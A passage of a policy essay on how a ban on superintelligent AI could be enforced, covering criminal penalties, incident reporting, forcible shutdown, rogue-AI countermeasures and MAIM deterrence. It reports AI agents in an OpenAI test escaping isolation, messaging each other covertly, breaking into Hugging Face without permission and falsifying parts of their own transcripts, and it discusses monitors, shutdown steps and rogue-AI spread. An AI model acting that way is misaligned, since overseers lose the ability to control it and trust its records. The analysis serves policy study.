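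Sentences can be far shorter than the maximum. In 2021, a court in Los Angeles sentenced the electrical engineer Yi-Chi Shih to five years and three months for conspiring to export chips with military uses to China. A jury had convicted him of that and several other crimes, which together carried a maximum of more than 200 years in prison.

The threat of 20 years in prison has not stopped chip smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, though the figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At about $30,000 a chip, Hsu's $160 million would have bought about 5,300 chips, or less than 4 per cent of the central estimate. The two figures don't cover exactly the same period, but the comparison fits the finding that heavy penalties deter poorly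 when offenders don't expect to be caught.

The rules also changed while the prosecutions were under way. On the day the Department of Justice announced Hsu's plea, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, one of the chips in the case, to approved customers in China. Hsu had still broken the law, because he had no licence. But a ban carries less moral weight when the government drops part of it for commercial reasons. A later president who decided that the country needed ASI could weaken a ban on it in the same way.

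In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would have banned AI imports from China, AI exports to China, joint AI research with China, and American investment in Chinese AI. Because the bill borrowed its penalties from export-control law, press reports warned that Americans could face 20 years in prison for downloading a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The bill did not limit how powerful AI could become, so an American company could still have legally built ASI without Chinese involvement.

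### Whether the ban would cover today's models

The bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" may be its weakest point. As Reason pointed out in November 2026, the term covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, including inside a company.

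The sponsors' press release claims that AI models can already do both. If so, leading developers would become criminals as soon as the law took effect, unless they destroyed or modified their best models first. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could dispute whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

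Tom's Guide reads the bill more mildly, saying it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Weaker models would probably stay legal, but that doesn't help the companies building the most advanced ones. Casar presumably wants the bill to reach those companies, since he said it would immediately halt certain dangerous abilities. That position is coherent, but it makes the bill a ban on some current AI as well as on a future superintelligence, and supporters should defend it as both.

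In *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Raus (2026) goes further and says that ASI has no technical, scientific or legal definition. He would rather enforce existing laws against fraud, hacking and theft. But a statute can supply its own definition, and the compute threshold for the pause is already quite precise. Laws against hacking take effect only after someone has broken into a computer, which is too late if the harm is as large as the sponsors fear.

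Courts might still find the wording too vague. Under the US Constitution, a criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a crime posed a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine a typical version of the crime and guess how dangerous it was. A test based on what "could lead to" ASI would require similar guesswork about something nobody has seen. The six listed traits are more definite, and a court might uphold them even if it rejected the general phrase.

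Developers could also claim free speech protection. American appeals courts have accepted that computer code can be speech, but in 2001 one of them upheld a ban on distributing a program that broke the encryption on DVDs, because the government was regulating what the program did. Model weights seem easier to regulate than ordinary code, since no human can read them as an explanation of anything. A ban on a training run would probably survive a court challenge on similar grounds. Punishing a scientist for publishing a training method would be much harder to justify. In 1979 the US government won a court order temporarily blocking a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

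### A scientist who went to prison

Governments have occasionally imprisoned scientists for research they considered too dangerous or unethical. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences.

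Official guidelines in China forbade starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but no specific law made it a crime. The court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine without a licence and found that his team had forged ethics documents. Legislators then created a specific offence, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and returned to research on gene editing.

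No other scientist is publicly known to have repeated He's experiment. The prison sentence may not be the reason, since most of his profession had condemned him long before the trial and there was little money to be made. The guidelines had also failed to deter He, who seems to have expected admiration. Several scientists abroad knew about his plans and did not raise the alarm publicly. The authorities learned of the births only when he and the press made them known, so the case is weak evidence about people who want to keep forbidden work secret.

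A frontier training run is harder to hide than an edited embryo, so in that respect a ban on large runs should be easier to enforce than a ban on embryo editing. But imprisoning He Jiankui removed one of very few people willing to do the work, whereas an AI company can replace an imprisoned executive within days. AI developers also have a lot of money at stake and many colleagues who admire what they do.

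Embryo editing may soon show what happens when a legally restricted technology attracts investors. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive, an American start-up whose backers included Sam Altman, was studying ways to edit embryos and had looked at countries where this might be legal. The company said it would not proceed unless research showed that the method was safe.

### Moving the work abroad

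Raus doubts that China would follow a national ban on ASI, and argues that the United States would restrict only itself while companies such as DeepSeek kept improving. Amodei likewise considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

Criminal law can do more about an American company that moves abroad than about a Chinese company that was never in the United States. An American founder who left would have to persuade his engineers to follow, rebuild his data centres and obtain export licences for some of the chips. The United States could also prosecute its own citizens for work they did overseas, as the Atomic Energy Act explicitly allows for work on atomic weapons. None of this would deter a developer in China who never planned to visit the United States.

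The sponsors recognise the gap, and their bill would direct the US government to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to keep others from building ASI. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel has proposed a similar ban with the support of the campaign group ControlAI. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the group is also working with legislators in other countries. A British ban would matter because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and because it would close one likely refuge for American researchers, but China's decision would matter far more.

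### Accidents that companies would rather hide

Much of what the public knows about AI accidents in 2026 came from the companies responsible for them. According to MeriTalk, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reported three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems, and Meta acknowledged another. The sponsors used these admissions to argue for their bill. If the bill had been law, the admissions could also have been evidence that the companies possessed banned systems, since the ability to hack past restrictions is one of the traits it lists.

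Aviation offers some evidence that people report more incidents when they don't fear punishment. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that let air traffic controllers report most incidents confidentially and without being punished. Controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the year after, according to a 2004 guide by the Global Aviation Information Network, an industry safety group. They were reporting things they had previously kept to themselves, although publicity for the new system may account for part of the increase.

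An obvious answer is to make reporting compulsory and punish concealment more heavily. Suppose a company has an accident that no outsider has noticed. If it reports the accident, it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a penalty F. If it stays silent, it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will find out and impose a penalty G. Silence is the better choice for the company unless:

0.05 × G > 0.5 × F

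The penalty for concealment must therefore be more than ten times the penalty for the accident. If the accident could lead to dissolution and 20 years in prison, there is no penalty ten times heavier.

To encourage AI companies to report violations, lawmakers would have to reduce the penalty for those that report or raise the chance of discovery. The Department of Justice already reduces penalties in ordinary corporate cases, where a company that promptly discloses its own crime, cooperates and repairs the damage can often avoid prosecution. A similar rule for AI could protect a company that reported a banned ability within a few days and stopped using the model. The protection would have to end if the company kept training, because otherwise it could gain immunity by reporting and then continue as before.

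To discover more accidents, regulators need inspectors inside the laboratory or employees who can report safely. Outsiders usually notice an accident that damages another company, as Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems, but they can't see a model's failed attempt to escape. Such near misses would show regulators which safeguards were weakening before anyone got hurt, and they are the easiest accidents for a company afraid of punishment to hide.

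## Shutting down AI systems by force

A criminal case can take years, but a dangerous AI system may do its damage within days. Forcible shutdown, by legal order or by physical or cyber means, can work even when the developer isn't afraid of prison or nobody meant the system to be dangerous.

To shut down an AI system within one country, someone has to notice the danger, find the legal power to act, issue an order, cut off the machines, secure the weights and check that nothing starts up again. Two events in the summer of 2026 tested most of these steps. OpenAI could have switched off its own agents at any time, but it didn't realise what they were doing. The US government got a leading model withdrawn worldwide within hours, but on legal grounds that lawyers still dispute.

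### Noticing the danger

The victim of the first event was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the warning signs began in May, when agents that were supposed to work in isolation started leaving each other messages in a shared software service.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
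| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but the staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the shared service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
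| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI reveals suspicious activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and blocks the test |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work with the main model's family, and locks the weights away |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds another version of the model and shuts it down |

OpenAI realised what the agents had done only twelve days after they returned to the internet, and partly by luck. Its staff had found some Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

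Hugging Face did more to stop the attack than OpenAI, which began its own shutdown a week after the attack had ended. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it detected the intruder with the help of AI, removed it and rebuilt the affected machines. Many of the agents had already stopped by then. METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack, but that a large share of them stopped abruptly early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine.

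Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The decision of 27 June looks especially poor, because stopping an internal test is cheap. It makes sense to stop a system when:

p × H > C

Here p is the chance that the alarm is real, H is the harm that stopping would prevent, and C is the cost of stopping. If a week's pause in testing would cost $1 million and a break-out would cost $100 million, OpenAI should pause if it thinks the chance of a break-out is above 1 per cent. If the model were already on sale and withdrawing it would cost customers $50 million, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent. Shutdowns are therefore much easier to justify before release, when only the developer is likely to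 see the warning signs.

### Finding a legal power

The European Union has the clearer law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities can order companies to withdraw dangerous AI systems by a deadline they set, up to 15 working days away.

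These powers cover products, but OpenAI used the main model in the Hugging Face attack only for research and never meant to release it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they reach the market, so the Commission would probably have had nothing to recall.

The United States has no comparable law for AI models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would let a new department order companies to disconnect or disable them, but for now officials have to rely on laws written for other purposes. A judge can issue a warrant to seize computers that contain evidence of a crime. But hacking laws generally require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI described its agents' actions as unintended. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. Some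 people call this power an internet kill switch, but no court has decided whether it covers AI data centres.

In a national emergency, the president can also restrict dealings with foreigners. Congress exempted "informational materials" from that power, and a chatbot's answers arguably qualify. Partly for this reason, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the emergency power an even weaker basis for withdrawing a model than export-control law, which the government chose in June 2026.

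### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It had also given a smaller group of customers access to Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. On 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban applied inside the United States and abroad, and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

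Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the practical effect as a global kill switch. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the reason for the order. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter mentioned possible use of the models by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic believed the order was about a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that Amazon researchers had found. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the jailbreak had revealed only minor, already known software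 flaws that other public models could find. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

The head of the bureau that administers export controls told members of Congress that the government had made its own assessment, S&P Global reported. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence when it closed the service. It later added safeguards against the jailbreak, which suggests there was something to fix, although it would have had good reason to add them anyway to get the service back.

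The letter was a type of notice that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs an export licence, effective immediately. According to Just Security, the department had used such notices fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment. This time it cited a rule on military intelligence and a law that permits temporary controls on emerging technology.

Harvard Law Review found problems with both parts of the argument. The rule applies to military-intelligence users from certain countries, whereas the order covered nearly every foreigner. Using a model over the internet may also not be an export, since the customer receives answers but never the weights. The government could reply that rivals can collect enough answers to train a copy, but export rules don't normally treat the mere possibility of access as a transfer of technology. Rozenshtein considers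 the legal theory plausible, at least for the weights and perhaps for some dangerous answers. But he notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which implies that many members doubted existing law covered it.

Despite these doubts, Anthropic obeyed the shutdown order the same day. The first known lawsuit came eleven days later, on 23 June. A large company with American offices, customers and bank accounts will usually obey such an order before contesting it.

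The method may not work as well again. Export law gave the government no authority over American customers, who lost the model only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from everyone else. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises businesses to consider checking their users' nationality. If Anthropic does this, a similar letter would leave its models running for Americans. The order also left the weights on Anthropic's servers, where its American staff could apparently keep using them. Cutting off customers is enough when the danger comes from foreign customers, but it would not stop a model that was dangerous inside the company.

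### What a shutdown costs its users

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Greenberg Traurig warned that some businesses had built the model into sales systems and programming tools, sometimes through software that switched to the newest model automatically. Those businesses had to find and redirect every connection. But the model was only three days old and Anthropic's older models stayed available, so the suspension probably disrupted customers far less than losing a model they had relied on for a year would have.

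Italy is one of the few places where the effects of blocking an AI system have been measured. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. More people in Italy also began using tools that get around such blocks, so the ban partly failed to keep people off the service. Businesses have since connected AI to far more of their work, so a similar ban would now probably do more damage.

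A shutdown could also take AI tools away from people defending against an AI attack. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the July intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events, and said this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the material because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own machines. If a government switched off every leading commercial model in an emergency, other victims would also have to rely on downloadable models.

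In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models promptly and to take into account the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### Cutting off the machines

If a company ignored a shutdown order, officials would have to go to its data centres. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with computing equipment that can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW). Colossus 2 follows with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene with 824 MW. Together they can draw three and a half times as much power as the city of San Diego uses on average. All three are in the United States, so American courts have jurisdiction over them.

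Any list of data centres soon goes out of date. Although Colossus 2 still ranked first in September, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A shutdown order also has to reach the right companies, because the owner of a data centre may not control the models inside it. For example, Epoch lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user.

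Large data centres matter most for training new models, but a finished model can run on far fewer chips, and most of the world's AI chips are elsewhere. Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that its dataset covered the equivalent of 5.2 million Nvidia H100 chips in March 2026, out of 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025. Closing every site in the dataset would still have left about 15 million. Some of those are in large data centres that Epoch hasn't catalogued, but many must be in smaller ones that an inspector would take much longer to find.

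At each site, officials could cut the network connection or the power. Disconnecting the network is usually the better first step, because it prevents the system from reaching anyone outside while keeping the evidence intact. On 20 July, OpenAI similarly blocked all outgoing connections from the affected research environment temporarily. Cutting the power also stops a system that is dangerous inside the building, but it erases the machines' working memory and may interrupt service for other customers who rent computers there.

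A sudden shutdown would also affect the electricity grid. In July 2024 a fault in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power almost simultaneously, and the grid lost roughly 1,500 MW of demand. Operators had to bring the voltage down, although there was no blackout. Shutting down New Carlisle alone could remove two-thirds as much demand, so an emergency shutdown would need the grid operator's help. Cutting off the public supply doesn't necessarily turn off the computers, since they may switch to backup power, as in Virginia. Officials would need access to the backup generators and to any power station on the site.

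### Securing the weights

A company can restart a model on other machines as long as it has the weights. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI moved the affected weights into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. It wanted to find every copy and knew its own systems, yet it found another version of the model six days after reporting the shutdown complete. Inspectors dealing with an unwilling company would probably miss more copies.

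They would also have little time. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Over a connection that carries one gigabit a second, copying it takes:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds

That is a little over two hours. If a government gives a hostile company a week's notice of a hearing, the company has plenty of time to make copies. The government could instead act first and hold the hearing immediately afterwards, as courts sometimes do when they freeze a suspect's bank account. But that gives officials the kind of sudden, secret power that Anthropic objected to in June. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models, provided it comes from a statute with a clear and fair process.

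Officials must also decide whether to destroy the weights. Deletion prevents anyone from restarting that copy, but investigators may need the model to find out what went wrong. Storing the model securely keeps the evidence, but a later government or a thief could use it again.

Forcible shutdown doesn't work once a developer has published a model's weights. Companies such as the makers of GLM-5.2 let anyone download their models, and nobody has a complete list of the people who did. A court can order websites to remove the file, which makes new copies harder to find but doesn't delete copies already on private computers. The developer also can't withdraw the model by changing its own service, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, because the downloaded copies don't depend on that service.

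How much this weakens a shutdown depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap at about a year, and in October 2025, using a different measure, at about three months on average. If the gap is now in that range, withdrawing a closed model keeps its abilities from the public for about three months to a year. That may be long enough to repair vulnerable software. Anyone who thinks the world needs decades to make superhuman AI safe would also need governments to stop developers from publishing new weights.

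### Checking that it stays off

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database that uses satellite images and building permits to track their construction and power use. An inspector could use similar evidence to detect that a site that should be closed is still expanding. Pictures of a roof and its cooling equipment cannot show which model is running inside, so enforcing a ban on only one model, or only on training, requires access to the computers and their records.

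For METR's investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' thoughts and actions. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to give much of the reading to other AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. Inspectors should therefore check a system's records against evidence that the system cannot alter, such as independent measurements of electricity use and network traffic.

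A shutdown order also needs criteria for when to lift it. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, two days after discovering that agents had taken over the shared service. It had repaired the flaws it knew about, but its senior security staff had not understood the significance of the agents' message board, and the agents were back on the internet within a day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement for Fable 5 if Anthropic broke its commitments. That gives Anthropic a reason to keep its commitments, but leaves the decision to the same officials who made the original order without a public standard.

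### A harmful system in many countries

All these steps assume that the system is on machines whose owners a government can find and command. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do if that were no longer true. He imagines an AI outside human control that has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to threaten human well-being and the survival of the US government. He looks for options that could reach the whole world and that the United States could plausibly carry out alone at short notice, and finds three: electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI.

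The first option would be to explode nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics and power grids on the ground with the resulting pulses. Vermeer thinks this could work only if four assumptions held. One is that the pulses would do enough damage to the computers, which nobody can know without trying it. Ordinary buildings give some protection, and a windowless building with metal walls can weaken a pulse tenfold. Another is that the United States would have enough suitable weapons. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions.

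The attack would also have to do more harm to the AI than to people, who would lose much of the electricity and communication they needed to fight back. Finally, other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating against what looked like a first strike. If the four assumptions were independent and each had an even chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be about 6 per cent. Vermeer calls the option highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances, but even that seems too favourable.

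Shutting down the internet could make it harder for a rogue AI to spread and for its copies to work together. Vermeer considers interfering with the systems that direct internet traffic and physically disconnecting equipment. He judges that the technical barriers are formidable, the network has too many alternative routes for a complete shutdown, and the attempt would severely disrupt essential services. Egypt's government cut off most of the country for five days in January 2011 by giving orders to a small number of providers, but no government can give such orders to the whole world. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development put the direct cost of Egypt's shutdown at about $90 million or more, and Egypt was much less dependent on the internet than rich countries are today. Even without a connection, a copy of the AI in a working data centre would keep running.

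Vermeer's last option is to release other AI systems against the rogue one. He discusses "digital vermin", programs that would multiply and compete with it for computing resources, and "hunter/killer" AI that would find and disable it. If they worked as intended, these would do less collateral damage than nuclear explosions or a worldwide blackout. But they remain speculative, might not defeat a sophisticated opponent, and could themselves escape control. The July attack makes that last risk more concrete, since OpenAI's agents were only supposed to be solving test problems when they broke into another company.

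He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on preventing such a situation and planning together before one arises. This picture is somewhat bleaker than it needs to be because he deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to individual data centres, which he says are probably important to a wider strategy. If the governments with most of the world's chips agreed in advance to disconnect their own large data centres on the same day, they could take away much of a rogue AI's computing power without a nuclear explosion, though smaller installations would still be running.

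### Working out who is responsible

Governments would also have to agree on what was happening. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that tested this. In four runs, participants played senior members of the US National Security Council during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant and recommend a response to the president.

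Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they thought the attack came from China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. Many also thought that current capabilities were inadequate, and that if a rogue AI was responsible, it might have spread too far for an effective response. The scenario strongly influenced this last judgement, because it assumed wide spread from the start. The finding on attribution is more useful, because any serious cyberattack could raise the question of who was responsible.

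When Hugging Face announced an intrusion into its systems, it could tell that AI agents had carried it out, but not which model they used or who was running them. Two companies on good terms found the answer four days later by comparing their records. The United States and China would find it much harder to share such records during a crisis, and each would have reason to suspect the other of lying. If American officials wrongly blamed China for a rogue AI's attack, they might retaliate against the government whose help they needed to switch off the data centres the AI was using.

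## Threats of sabotage and strikes between states

In RAND's exercise, American officials risked attacking China by mistake. Some strategists want the two countries to threaten each other's AI projects so that neither dares to build ASI alone. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower knew that a nuclear attack on the other would lead to its own destruction.

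*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), under which any state that tries to gain dominance through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, is now Meta's chief AI officer. They thought a voluntary pause would fail because armed forces want the abilities it would rule out. They also opposed an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because China would see it from space and might attack it.

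### From spying to war

A state would escalate in stages, starting by spying on its rival's AI projects. If it found a dangerous one, it could secretly interfere with the training so that the finished model performed poorly. It would then move to cyberattacks that the victim was bound to notice, then to strikes on data centres, and finally to a wider war or threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes would probably be unnecessary, and want governments to get better at cyberattacks so that they don't have to bomb data centres.

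Superintelligence Strategy proposes that rival governments discuss the escalation ladder openly, so that the victim of a limited attack doesn't mistake it for the start of a war. It also recommends building data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, and leaving them open to attack. Leaving them undefended follows the example of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own defences because a side that felt safe from retaliation might have been tempted to strike first.

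Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" between AI powers. They say it requires no formal agreement, only that states recognise that their projects are easy to sabotage. There is little public evidence for this so far. When Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both Washington and Beijing in the spring of 2026, officials discussed an emergency channel between them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Neither government is publicly known to have threatened the other's data centres.

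Secret sabotage may have happened, but it would not confirm the claim, because a threat cannot deter states that don't know about it. MAIM makes more sense as a prediction of what states would do if ASI seemed close. For the prediction to come true, rivals must see a bid for ASI as a threat to their survival, detect it, be able to disable it, convince the state making the bid that they will, and leave states alone if they don't pursue ASI.

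### Whether rivals would fear for their survival

A successful ASI project could threaten a rival in two ways. If the builder kept control of the AI, it might invent weapons that made the rival's nuclear forces useless. If the builder lost control, the AI might endanger everyone, including the builder's allies.

The analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could get far enough ahead, since China and the United States are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a lead of months could become decisive once AI does all the research itself. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this an "intelligence recursion" and imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.

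Critics also question whether governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on it, and that analysts on both sides already know the arguments. Their answer is convincing about the agencies but less so about presidents, who would have to approve an attack on a nuclear power because of what an AI system might soon be able to do.

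Chinese officials did not seem to share the fear in 2024. People who were at talks in Switzerland that year told the Los Angeles Times that the officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Their alarm over Mythos suggests that they have since become more concerned, but that alarm was mainly about cyberattacks, which a state can fear from a rival without thinking that its own survival is at stake.

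### Detecting the project in time

A threat needs a red line, an act that the other side knows will bring an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as that red line. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if thousands of AIs were designing their successors without human help.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay that gives its author's view and not the institute's, lists seven conditions for deterrence, three of which concern red lines. The deterring state must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly, and it must be impossible to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line. The recursion makes a poor red line by all three conditions. Companies are handing over research to AI gradually, so a rival may never be able to name a day when the line was crossed. A model trained to write better software also gets better at AI research, whether or not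 its developers intended this. Its abilities can keep growing after training ends, in ways the developers fail to predict.

Rivals may also have too little time to react, since some researchers think a recursion could lead to ASI within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time. They add that a red line doesn't have to be exact. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the threshold.

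The comparison with a power grid supports the argument less than its proponents think. Everyone can see when a power grid fails, and the only doubt is how the United States would respond. In an AI laboratory, the event itself is hard to see. OpenAI took twelve days to realise what its own agents were doing in July 2026, and a foreign intelligence service would have to work out more from less information.

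Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose that states threaten sabotage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI inspectors could one day examine a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules, which would keep other secrets safe. But the argument is circular, as noted in the essay in MIRI's series, because a state that can't tell when a rival has crossed the line can't credibly threaten to punish it for doing so, and so can't use that threat to obtain inspections. The state could threaten something else, such as unrelated data centres or trade, but that would be closer to blackmail than to enforcing a red line.

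### Disabling it

Hendrycks and colleagues are confident that states can disable a rival's project. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or saboteurs could still get in. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI laboratories have remarkably lax security and that the supply of the best chips is easy to interrupt.

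A determined state could probably damage almost any AI project, but it is less clear that the damage would last. Developers watch a model's progress closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier saved copy. Attacks on hardware would have to reach chips of different kinds, run by different companies, before anyone turned them off. *Refining MAIM* describes war games, which its author took part in, where the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The attacks slowed both sides but did not stop AI development in any game the author saw. The author admits that this is a limited sample, and players in a war game mostly learn what its designers believe about sabotage.

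Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a project. They argue that sabotage shows the builder that its rivals are serious, forces it to spend money on protection, and may push it towards less dangerous methods. If the builder carries on, its rivals have better grounds for stronger action. Hendrycks and Khoja make a reasonable case for using sabotage to gain time, but they give up much of the original claim that a builder must expect to fail. A state that expects only a delay may start earlier.

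### Believing the threat

The builder must also believe that its rival will carry out the attack. A secret cyberattack has few downsides for the attacker, so the threat is believable. But if the victim blames a fault in its own software, it learns nothing from the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on the victim knowing who was responsible, since the risk of sabotage is a deterrent no matter who would carry it out. That is true as long as the victim knows it was sabotaged. However, a victim that blames the wrong country may retaliate against it.

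An open strike leaves no such doubt, but it could start a war with a nuclear power, so a state may hesitate to carry out the most damaging attacks. Its threat to take a larger step up the ladder is easier to believe if it has already taken several small ones.

Even a threat of sabotage that everyone believes might not deter a state from pursuing its project. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr observed that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. It may therefore as well try. This may be the most damaging objection to MAIM. To overcome it, rivals must threaten something worse than the loss of the project, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. This changes the threat from denial to punishment, which strategists generally consider more likely to lead to war.

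Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state would not pursue dominance at all costs if it expected the full range of responses they describe. They may be right, but only because those responses go beyond sabotage. Losing a data centre is a weak reason to stop for a government that expects its survival to depend on ASI.

### Leaving a compliant state alone

For a threat to work, obeying it must also be safer than disobeying it, as Schelling argued. Under MAIM, a state that builds only ordinary AI should therefore be safe from attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections partly so that nobody attacks a data centre that merely runs chatbots.

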